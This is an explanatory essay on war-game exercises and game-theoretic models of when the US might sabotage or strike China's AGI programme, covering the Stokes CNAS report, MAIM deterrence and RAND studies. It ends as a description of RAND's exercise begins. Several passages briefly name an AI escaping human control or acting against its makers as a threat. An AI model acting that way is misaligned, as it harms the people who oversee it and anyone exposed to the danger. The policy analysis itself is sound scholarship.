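# Scenario exercises for deciding when a state should intervene to halt a rival's AI development

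## What the exercises ask and where the question came from

A scenario exercise is a structured rehearsal in which people make decisions inside an invented situation. Governments and think tanks have long used these exercises to prepare for wars and crises. In the past few years, some analysts have used them to study when and how a state would act to slow or stop a rival's work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In nearly all of the published work, the rivals are the United States and China.

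*Superpowers and AGI* states the question most plainly. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published it on 27 August 2026. It recommends that US policymakers run a scenario exercise to test when and how their country might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Intervention here means an act outside normal peacetime statecraft, such as sabotage, a cyberattack or military force.

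The exercise is one of nine recommendations, and several of the others are relevant to it. Stokes wants the government to build a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. Without such tracking, a president would have little evidence for deciding whether to intervene. He also wants the US to discuss AGI with China and with allies through diplomatic channels, to keep its resources and technology from helping China's AI development, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The remaining four recommendations, on matters such as research bets and cushioning society against AGI's effects, have little to do with intervention.

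Stokes takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive. He stipulates a world in which it is imminent or already exists, and works through the choices in four phases: both states pursue AGI, one state is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. A state that intervened early would be attacking a programme that might never succeed, while one that intervened later would be attacking a rival that might already have AGI to retaliate with. Stokes also warns that the phases could blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable. That would be a problem for exercise designers, because asking *when* to intervene assumes that someone could recognise the moment.

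Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work at all. If turning AGI into power takes years, a state that has fallen behind has time to try other options before intervening. But one of the five ways Stokes thinks AGI could shift the balance of power is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where an AI system acts against its makers' intentions. A government that feared such an accident might want to stop a rival's programme even if it expected the rival to gain nothing from it.

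### The options, and the risk attached to each

Stokes discusses responses ranging from diplomacy through espionage and sabotage to missiles and bombs. Espionage differs from the others because stealing a rival's technology is meant to help a state catch up and leaves the rival's programme running. Stokes considers theft justified "legally and normatively" by China's alleged record of taking American intellectual property. He concedes that for decades the United States has not organised its intelligence services to collect technological secrets.

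Sabotage could come through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations, according to passages in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in *Съветник на Обама* ("Obama Adviser"), reports his reason: states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. States have put up with a great deal of spying and network intrusion, but those precedents may not extend to an operation meant to cripple a programme that the victim believes to be decisive.

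Stokes puts attack with missiles and bombs last and calls it the most dangerous option, with the highest risk of escalation. He notes that conventional munitions can destroy data centres, but that bombing them would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed with each other. Government agencies would have to weigh the chance that a strike led to general war. He considers strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, as well as strikes before China has developed one. Dir.bg reasonably complains that he does not work through how China would probably respond, which an exercise with a live opponent could help show.

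Attacks on data centres have a recent precedent. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guards launched drones at Amazon-owned data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called it the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centres in military history. Because it took place during a war, it is a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed state would answer a strike in peacetime.

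### What the press made of it

Much of the coverage derived from one South China Morning Post story about the report and an online event the following week, at which Stokes spoke. In the story's headline, which ludditus copied onto a personal blog in *Look who wants to start another war!*, the US was "urged to consider military strikes". Wilkins (2026) kept the word "consider" in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but TechRadar's headline writer dropped it. The strikes finally became a "recommendation" in *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

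Stokes recommends an exercise, and he wants agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. None of the nine recommendations is to carry out a strike. His proposals are much more modest than the headlines suggest, but a government that knows what evidence would justify a strike is closer to being able to order one. TechRadar also attributed to Stokes the view that AGI is inevitable, which his own summary contradicts. CNAS, if anything, understated the report's discussion of strikes. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter of 2 September, introduced the report as a study of the choices and risks facing both sides and didn't mention strikes.

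Chinese outlets reacted angrily. The news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) carried the charge that Stokes had used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, pushing a technological contest towards hot war. The Global Times, a newspaper under Communist Party control, went further, calling talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". Its editors also made two more substantive points. The first was that ideas from CNAS can become policy because it has close ties to official Washington (Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, was one of its founders). The second was that once any country can label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, no country's are safe. TechRadar's writer raised the same worry, asking whether China would then be justified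 in bombing American data centres. Some American analysts also objected, including William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, who thought it reckless to strike data centres over how they might be used in future.

The Global Times editors wrote of a "preemptive strike", but the strike Stokes discusses, on a programme that has not yet produced AGI, would be preventive. Preemptive action answers an attack that a state believes to be imminent, while preventive action means attacking now to stop a danger expected later. International lawyers disagree about how far self-defence reaches, but a state has a much stronger case if it claims to be forestalling an imminent attack than if it claims to be averting a danger some years away. So the editors condemned the idea but used a term that makes it sound more defensible than it is. American writers also use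 the word loosely. A CNAS commentary (2025) described one school of thought as favouring "military preemption" to ensure that nobody can build AGI, which is strictly speaking prevention.

At the online event, before the Global Times editorial appeared, Stokes explained what he thinks the preparation is for. He compared it with the early nuclear period, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and used that science to work out policy. The editors quoted the same remark as proof that the aim had been to influence policy from the start. Both readings can be true, since Stokes did want to influence policy by having officials think the decision through before they had to make it.

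### Where the question came from

RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the early Cold War, did most of the intellectual groundwork. According to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND's initiative on the subject began in December 2023, and its central question is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. In February 2025 the same two researchers set out what they called five hard national security problems. AGI might produce a sudden and decisive "wonder weapon"; it might shift the balance of power more broadly, through economies and societies; it might help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction; it might become an actor in its own right, outside human control; and pursuing it might itself make the world less stable.

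The wonder weapon is the problem that leads most directly to intervention. In testimony to a Senate committee in March 2025, reported by The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre gave the example of an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to strike back by the same means. The first state to build such a weapon would have a first-mover advantage, a lasting and perhaps decisive gain in power. A rival that believed this would also have to believe that waiting was dangerous, since it might have lost the means to respond by the time the weapon appeared, and so could come to see the other country's AI research as something to stop rather than match.

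Every step in this argument can be disputed. *The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, treats AGI as a "non-kinetic" innovation that would bring strategic surprise only if its applications were both transparent and integrated into military capabilities. Such integration usually takes time, and other states can often see it happening. If the essay is right, a state leading in AI would not suddenly gain a usable revolutionary weapon, and its rivals would have some warning.

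The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal, published in March 2025, holds that rivals will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It turned intervention from an implication of the wonder-weapon argument into a named strategy. Games built to examine intervention followed, including RAND's Day After exercises, in which players advise a US president, and Breakwater, in which both rivals develop AI and can attack each other.

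### What the players are deciding about

Defining AGI is a problem for these exercises from the start. Stokes uses the term for systems that achieve human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Mitre and Predd include superhuman levels as well, and they describe the threshold to AGI as unknown and "potentially unknowable". It matters a great deal whether a rival has a system that equals a competent office worker or one that outperforms every expert. In *Infinite Potential*, an account of some of RAND's exercises, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who expected it to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

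It is unclear whether China is trying to build AGI. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology that will boost manufacturing, health care and much else, and are not aiming at AGI. Stokes thinks that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. An exercise that opens with China racing to build AGI therefore assumes an answer to a question that specialists still dispute.

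Suppose that CNAS held the exercise that Stokes recommends. The players act as the president's advisers a few years from now. The organisers give them an *inject*, a piece of new information such as a moderate-confidence intelligence report that a Chinese company's latest system can do most of the company's own research. The players argue, ask for facts that the organisers may or may not provide, and agree on a recommendation. If the exercise ends there, with nobody playing China, it is a *tabletop exercise*. In a *wargame*, a second team would play China, and the consequences of each side's moves would carry into the next turn. Somebody would then have to decide whether an act of sabotage had worked and whether China had found out who was responsible. This is *adjudication*, and organisers do it by fixed rules, by dice or by their own judgement. One session with one set of players is a *run*.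 If organisers hold several runs and change only one inject between them, they can begin to see whether that piece of information affects what people choose.

Practitioners use these labels somewhat loosely. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes what it calls a tabletop exercise with members of two House committees. A bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Because it had an opposing player, the exercise was at least partly a wargame.

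Stokes wants to locate an *intervention threshold*, the point in evidence or in rival capability at which a state would choose to intervene. Advisers who would approve sabotage if they were certain that a rival had reached some level of capability might hold back if their only evidence came from a single source. The threshold also depends on the means, since people will presumably want less proof for a deniable cyber operation than for an air strike. A planner can therefore learn very little from a finding that a group "would intervene at AGI" without also knowing how sure the group had to be and what it was prepared to do.

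The exercises produce a record of the players' choices, their reasons, and a list of what they wanted to know but could not find out. They do not produce a forecast. If six groups out of eight choose sabotage, that does not mean a real president would do so with a probability of 75 per cent, or that the occasion will ever arise, because the organisers decided that there would be a breakthrough, what the players would know about it, and very often which responses were available. The list of unanswered questions may be the most useful result. If an adviser refuses to recommend a strike until someone can tell her whether the rival keeps copies of the system elsewhere, intelligence agencies can start working on that question well before any crisis.

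## Formal models of when intervening would pay

The simplest formal model of the decision uses four quantities. Let p be the probability that the rival's programme yields a decisive advantage, L the loss the state would suffer if it did, q the chance that intervention would prevent that loss, and C the expected harm from the retaliation and war that might follow. An adviser who asks whether the rival keeps copies of its system elsewhere is trying to estimate q.

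### The simplest threshold

A state that waits should expect to lose p × L. A state that intervenes should expect to lose C, plus p × (1 − q) × L for the cases in which the programme would have succeeded and the intervention fails to stop it. Intervening is the better choice when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

p × q × L > C

and the intervention threshold is therefore

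p* = C/(qL).

Suppose L is 100 and q is 0.4. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| Expected cost of retaliation and war (C) | Threshold | What the state should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | Intervene if a decisive advantage is more than 25 per cent likely |
| 30 | 0.75 | Intervene if it is more than 75 per cent likely |
| 50 | 1.25 | Never intervene, since no probability exceeds 1 |

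With these numbers, an intervention can prevent at most 40 of the possible loss of 100. If intervening would itself cause an expected loss of 50, the state should not intervene, even when it is certain that the rival will succeed.

A threshold of 0.25 is low. If a state judged probabilities accurately and attacked whenever its estimate was 25 per cent, three in four of its attacks would hit a programme that was never going to give anyone a decisive advantage, and every attack would risk war.

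That risk probably makes up most of C. If the loss from a general war is set at 1,000, ten times the loss from falling behind, and all lesser costs are ignored, a 1 per cent chance of war makes C equal to 10, a 3 per cent chance makes it 30, and a 5 per cent chance makes it 50. A difference of four percentage points in the risk of war therefore covers the table's whole range, from attacking on a one-in-four chance to never attacking. No intelligence agency can estimate the chance of war that finely, so two reasonable advisers who agreed about everything else could end up at opposite ends of the table.

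The threshold also depends on the means of intervention. Suppose a cyber operation has a 20 per cent chance of working and an expected cost of 4, while an air strike has an 80 per cent chance and an expected cost of 40. The cyber operation beats doing nothing once p passes 0.2, and the strike does once p passes 0.5. But a state that has both options does better with the cyber operation until p reaches 0.6.

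### Delay, and the chance to act later

The formula assumes that a successful intervention removes the danger for good. Usually an intervention would only delay the danger, since a rival can rebuild a data centre and its researchers will remember what they learned. If the delay avoids only a fraction of the loss, the threshold is C divided by the product of q, L and that fraction. With C at 10, a delay that avoids half the loss doubles the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5. If it avoids only a quarter, the threshold reaches 1, and attacking is not worthwhile on any evidence short of certainty.

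The value of the delay depends on how the state uses it. The state might catch up, strengthen its own defences or negotiate a limit on both programmes. A state with no such plan gains very little. It could attack again when the rival recovered, but it would again risk retaliation, and the rival would by then have learned to protect itself.

The formula also treats waiting as never acting, but in practice a state can often wait and decide later with better evidence. Suppose the state will learn for certain within a year whether the rival's programme will succeed, and can then intervene with the same chance of success and at the same cost as it could now. It should always wait, because waiting spares it from attacking a programme that would have failed anyway.

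That changes if the opportunity may disappear. Let w be the probability that the state will still be able to act next year. The threshold for acting now becomes C/((1 − w)qL + wC), which reduces to the simple formula, C/(qL), when w is 0. With C at 10, L at 100 and q at 0.4, the threshold is about 0.77 if the opportunity is 90 per cent likely to last, 0.4 if it is 50 per cent likely to last, and 0.25 if it is sure to disappear.

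If players learn from an inject that the rival will move its computers out of reach next month, they could be right to switch from waiting to attacking, even though they have learned nothing about whether the programme will succeed. For the same reason, a state that sets out to protect its programme may bring on the attack it fears, if the protection takes time to build and the rival can see it coming.

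### Why a rising rival's promises may not help

A state in this position could try to make a deal in which the rival promises to share the benefits of AGI, or never to use it for coercion. Since war would harm both states, there should be some agreement that both prefer to fighting. Preventive-war theory, which the political scientist James Fearon gave much of its modern form in the 1990s, explains why they may fail to reach it. A state that expects a rival to overtake it can't rely on the rival's promise of later restraint, because once the rival is stronger it will have a strong reason to ask for better terms.

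An example, again with invented numbers, shows how this can lead to war even when both sides correctly foresee the future. Two states divide something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. A war would settle the division of whatever remains and cost each of them 10. The state that is stronger now would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 per cent chance next year.

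If the stronger but declining state fights now, it can expect 80 per cent of 200, less the cost of 10, which is 150. Its rival can expect 30. An agreement to split everything 80–20 in both years would give them 160 and 40, so both would do better than in a war. Next year, however, the rival could expect 70 from a war over the remaining 100, so it would concede at most 30 of the 80 it had promised. Even if the rival handed over the entire 100 this year, the declining state would end up with only 130, so it fights now for an expected 150.

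There is more room for a bargain if the reversal is only a possibility. With the same numbers, a large enough concession now can keep the peace as long as the chance of the reversal is below two-thirds. Uncertainty about whether AGI will deliver anything is therefore one reason for patience, but a government convinced that its rival's breakthrough is inevitable no longer has that reason, whether or not it is right.

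Fearon has since written about AGI, and he thinks the reversal would be much smaller than people fear. His chapter appears in a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, which Perry World House and RAND published in September. He argues that AGI is unlikely to change the central fact of the nuclear age, that each major nuclear power can destroy the others. A state with AGI could not count on disarming a well-prepared nuclear opponent in a first strike, or on perfectly defending against the weapons that survived. The operation would be enormously complex, nobody could test it realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, take its systems off the network or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with a vast economic and conventional military lead could not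 safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

Fearon's argument implies a smaller loss, L, in the threshold formula. If the loss is 25 instead of 100, a state facing a cost of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of success has a threshold of 1, and the case for attacking disappears. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction or subvert societies. If he's right, disabling one government's programme would do little good unless it also kept the technology from spreading.

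But a government acts on what it believes L to be. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even if a disarming strike guided by AGI is technically infeasible, the fear that a rival is about to achieve one could be enough to motivate preventive action. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Fearon's argument can prevent a war only if leaders on both sides accept it, and an exercise could at least test whether hearing it changes what advisers recommend.

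### Racing as a game

The threshold formula treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival also decides whether to race and how fast, based partly on what it expects its opponent to do. Game theory studies such decisions, in which each player's best choice depends on the other's.

RAND has published several such models. The simplest is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which is faster but puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, its benefit from using AGI once the technology exists. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance of winning, x, but it is less than half. If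 either or both accelerate, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

If its rival holds back, a country should accelerate only when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than the shared cost, c. The left side is the country's expected gain from improving its odds of being first. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2 (these are not RAND's numbers). The expected gain from accelerating is then 24, and the kind of game the two countries are playing depends on whether the shared cost is above or below that.

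| Shared cost (c) | Both on baseline | The country that accelerates alone | The country left on baseline | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 74 | 26 | 50 each |
| 30 | 60 each | 54 | 6 | 30 each |

When the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Accelerating yields 74 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if the rival accelerates. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although both would get 60 if they held back.

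When the shared cost is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back, since that gives it a payoff of 60 instead of 54. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, for a payoff of 30 instead of 6. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. A greater danger makes restraint possible in this model but never guarantees it.

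That last result comes from assuming that once one country has accelerated, both face the full danger, and the second adds nothing to it by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerated programmes were more dangerous than one. If the second programme added enough risk, a country might do best to hold back even while its rival raced. How much the danger grows as more countries race is partly a technical question about accidents, which planners could ask AI researchers to help answer.

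In a second version the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose for simplicity that each picks one strategy and keeps to it. Let s be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, G what each country earns per round while both hold back, and F what a country earns per round by accelerating alone. Restraint is then stable if

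((1 − s)/s) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < G − F.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the table, the temptation to accelerate is 24 minus 10, or 14. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive this round, restraint holds as long as it earns each country about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 14 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems to get closer.

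The countries could also punish each other for accelerating. In one arrangement, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is likely to be a long way off and both countries are better off until then under mutual restraint than under mutual racing. It fails if each country can accelerate without the other finding out.

The model is seriously limited as a guide to intervention because neither country can attack. Abraham and colleagues built it to study racing, and a country can respond to a rival's acceleration only by accelerating too. They also assume that both countries agree about all the payoffs, whereas advisers in an exercise tend to argue about them.

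### Adding sabotage

Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts with a game that the United States and China play once, in which each can sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the better choice for each country whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other.

The structure can be reproduced with invented payoffs. Suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each country does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, so both sabotage. Neither has to believe that the other is about to achieve a breakthrough. Sabotage in this game is a routine policy rather than the single momentous decision that Stokes wants officials to rehearse.

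Root then adds the arrival of destabilising wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, one at a time, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition is the standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, as in the version with punishments that Abraham and colleagues describe. That remedy depends on each side being able to punish the other later. If a breakthrough might end the contest at any moment, or if early gains compound, repetition gives each side more to lose by holding back.

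Finally, Root adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these could make cooperation possible. The invented payoffs show one way this could happen, if sabotage by either side or both creates a shared danger that lowers each country's payoff by 2. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes stable. Mutual sabotage is stable too, because it gives each country −1, while a country that stopped on its own would get −2. The result is the same coordination game as before, reached from a different starting point.

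Shared danger can favour either restraint or attack. In these games it discourages a state from racing or sabotaging because the state's own actions create some of the danger. In the threshold formula, danger created by the rival's programme is part of L, and a larger L makes attacking more attractive. A government that feared a Chinese loss of control might therefore conclude that it should stop its own programme if China would stop too, and attack if China would not. Players who say they are worried about misalignment could argue for either course, depending on whether they think a deal is available.

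### The case that restraint is rational

Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) are much more hopeful. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in November by the online forum Just Security, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. Root also applies game theory to the United States and China, so at least one of three assumptions must differ for them to reach such different conclusions.

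Whether restraint is rational depends most obviously on the size of the shared danger compared with the prize for being first. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, mutual restraint is individually rational if the shared cost, c, is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) and irrational if it is smaller. With the illustrative numbers above, someone who thinks the shared cost is 30 and someone who thinks it is 10 will disagree about whether rational states would hold back. Game theory can't settle that disagreement; they would need evidence about AI accidents and how long a lead would last.

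The second assumption is that states can verify each other's restraint. Even in a coordination game, restraint is only rational for a state that expects its rival to hold back too. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If that is right, each government has grounds to expect restraint from its rival. But if inspectors could miss a secret programme, each state again risks being the only one to hold back.

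The third is what the players can do. The countries in Root's games can sabotage each other, and in the first game they get no warning and no second chance. A treaty to limit training would still leave sabotage possible. Each state would have to trust that the other was neither racing nor secretly sabotaging it, and sabotage may be harder to detect than racing.

Babic and Wong (2026), writing in Fortune, compared the competition to a stag hunt, an older name for the coordination game. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, though either could catch a rabbit alone. In this comparison, the stag stands partly for preventing mistakes, such as an escalatory spiral that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. The comparison is useful because a mistaken estimate of p is what would lead a state to attack a programme that was going to fail. But the stag hunt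 still has the weakness noted earlier, since a hunter who doubts his partner should go after the rabbit.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a newer, two-stage model of where the doubt comes from. Each state first chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it needs for domestic purposes. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state chooses whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying, so whether restraint is feasible depends on the rival that finds transparency more burdensome.

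In this model, fear of catastrophe deters some cheating because a cheat shares the danger it creates. Only detection can deter a state that cheats purely to get ahead, and detection matters less as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish anyone. RAND's researchers suggest preparing instruments that would tie what a state receives after AGI to how it behaved beforehand. It is unclear how the winner would be made to honour such an arrangement, which looks very much like the earlier problem of holding a rising rival to its promises.

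So the hopeful and gloomy models do not contradict each other. Restraint is rational when the shared danger is large and each side can check on the other, but these conditions may well be weakest when governments are most tempted to intervene.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that relies on the threat of sabotage rather than on trust. The paper focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a much more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI.

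Hendrycks and colleagues start from the position of the state that is behind. If a rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the state's survival depends on the rival's goodwill. If the rival loses control, everyone's survival is in danger. A major power will accept neither outcome, they argue, so it will disable the rival's project before it gets that far. Since each side knows this, neither should make a bid for dominance. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and describe it as the default that AI powers already face, because they consider a large AI project easy to sabotage and very expensive to protect.

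The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. But under MAIM a state threatens to strike before the rival has attacked anyone, in order to deny it a capability, rather than to punish an attack afterward. MAIM, like MAD, could succeed without anyone using force, but a state that carries out a MAIM threat is taking preventive action.

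Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement would need maintenance. Each side's readiness to sabotage and the order in which it would escalate would have to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Only states that can be expected to act rationally should hold large stocks of AI chips. States should be able to disable a project without physical force, and should build large data centres far from cities. They would also need to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI, and the proposal relies on both inspections and spying for this.

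MAIM fits quite neatly into the game by Abraham and colleagues, although they don't discuss it. If a state expects its rival to sabotage it for accelerating, then accelerating improves its odds of being first by less. In the earlier example, the country on baseline had a 20 per cent chance of winning against one that accelerated. Suppose the threat of sabotage raised this to 40 per cent. The expected gain from accelerating would fall from 24 to 8, below the shared cost of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Sabotage would not have to be very reliable to have this effect. But this assumes that sabotage costs nothing and that the victim doesn't retaliate, and most criticism of MAIM concerns those two assumptions.

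#### Escalation

A state can credibly threaten sabotage only if p × q × L is greater than C, since otherwise carrying out the threat would leave it worse off. The rival can raise C by promising to retaliate. If L is 100 and q is 0.4, p × q × L cannot exceed 40, so the threat stops being credible once the rival convinces its opponent that the expected cost is 50. MAIM therefore works only if each side leaves the other's sabotage largely unpunished, at a time when both are supposed to believe that their survival is at stake.

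Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated the proposal for RAND soon after it appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they objected that threatening to sabotage a rival's development is "unilateral and coercive". Mazarr has since developed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He considers the threat in MAIM not credible, and would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

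Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the RAND critics in the online publication AI Frontiers. They think the charge of coercion confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the state bidding for total dominance is the one acting unilaterally, and a rival that threatens its project is trying to preserve a balance of power. They argue that such a bid can be considered an act of war because superintelligence might let its owner escape the nuclear deterrence that now keeps states from destroying each other. They accept that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt to strategic realities, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

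The reply is stronger on legitimacy than on escalation. C depends on how the victim sees the attack, so whether the attacker is in the right makes little difference to it. A government that believes it is running a commercial AI industry will not see its own work as a bid for total power. The argument about norms is more relevant to C, since states would retaliate less if they came to accept sabotage as part of the competition. But the norms around nuclear weapons developed after Hiroshima had shown what the weapons could do. For MAIM to work, states would have to accept the norm before anybody builds a superintelligence, and so before any comparable demonstration.

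#### Whether sabotage would work

The forecaster Peter Wildeford is among those who doubt that sabotage would succeed. Nuclear deterrence is persuasive partly because nobody doubts that the weapons would destroy their targets. A state considering sabotage would not know whether it had found the whole programme, or how long the rival would take to recover. If q falls from 0.4 to 0.1, with L at 100 and C at 10, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 1. An unreliable attack also warns the rival and gives it a reason to hide what is left.

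Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that burying or otherwise hardening data centres would add years to construction and take money away from computing, so a state that protected its project would also slow it down. That makes sense for a project that depends on a few enormous sites. It's less persuasive if the decisive step is an idea, or if the rival can run its system on computers scattered around the country. A state that would need to attack several times would only be delaying its rival, and would face the consequences of each attack.

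*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, restates MAIM as three claims leading to two conclusions and reviews the reasons for doubting each claim. The first claim concerns what China would expect to lose if the United States developed superintelligence on its own. Separating the claims is useful because the argument can fail if any one of them is false. If each were 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only about a third.

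Even if the threat of sabotage that MAIM describes would not stop a determined government, officials in Washington and Beijing still have to consider it, and that may restrain them a little. But MAIM is a stable regime only if the risk of retaliation is low enough to make the threat believable and sabotage is reliable enough to make the threat matter. Nobody has shown that both are true.

### Making attack less tempting

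Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues asks instead how a state could keep a rival from attacking its AI programme. He sorts strategies into three kinds. Denial means making an attack look unlikely to succeed, by hardening or concealing facilities and making them more resilient. Punishment means threatening to retaliate, which is difficult when an attack is limited or deniable and the victim may not know who was responsible. Positive inducements, such as transparency or agreements to share technology, make the status quo more attractive than an attack. In the threshold formula, denial lowers q and punishment raises C, while inducements mostly lower L, since a rival that expects a share of the benefits has less to fear from coming second.

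Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a full strategy around resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as it can. They do not aim to win the race or restrict its pace. The strategy involves making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as these change.

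The two measures reduce different countries' incentives to attack. A more resilient American AI industry lowers the chance that a Chinese attack on it would succeed, so China has less reason to try. Better countermeasures against Chinese AI reduce what the United States would lose if China got ahead, so the United States has less reason to attack. If they cut that loss, L, from 100 to 50, with C at 10 and q at 0.4, the American threshold doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The United States can benefit from these countermeasures without trusting China or knowing how far along the Chinese programme is.

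It is less clear that American resilience would reassure a rival. China could see an effort to protect data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, and if the work took years, it might think it was running out of time to intervene. Countermeasures could also alarm China if it thought they might weaken its own deterrent. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is therefore probably safest if a state begins early, before anyone thinks a decisive advantage is close.

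AGI Rideout is also hard to combine with MAIM. A state that relies on MAIM wants AI projects on both sides to stay vulnerable, because the threat of sabotage restrains them, whereas a state following AGI Rideout wants its own projects to survive an attack. A government has to choose between the two before it spends money on protecting its data centres. The choice depends largely on whether it thinks sabotage would deter a rival from racing or merely start a war.

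## Exercises in which a simulated US cabinet responds to a rival's breakthrough

Nobody knows the values required by the formulas in the previous section. In a real crisis, a few senior officials would have to guess them in a meeting, with very little time and an incomplete intelligence report. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate that meeting. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in emergencies, and have two hours to decide what to recommend.

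### How a Day After exercise works

RAND researchers had developed the Day After format for other defence problems by the early 2000s. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI version step by step.

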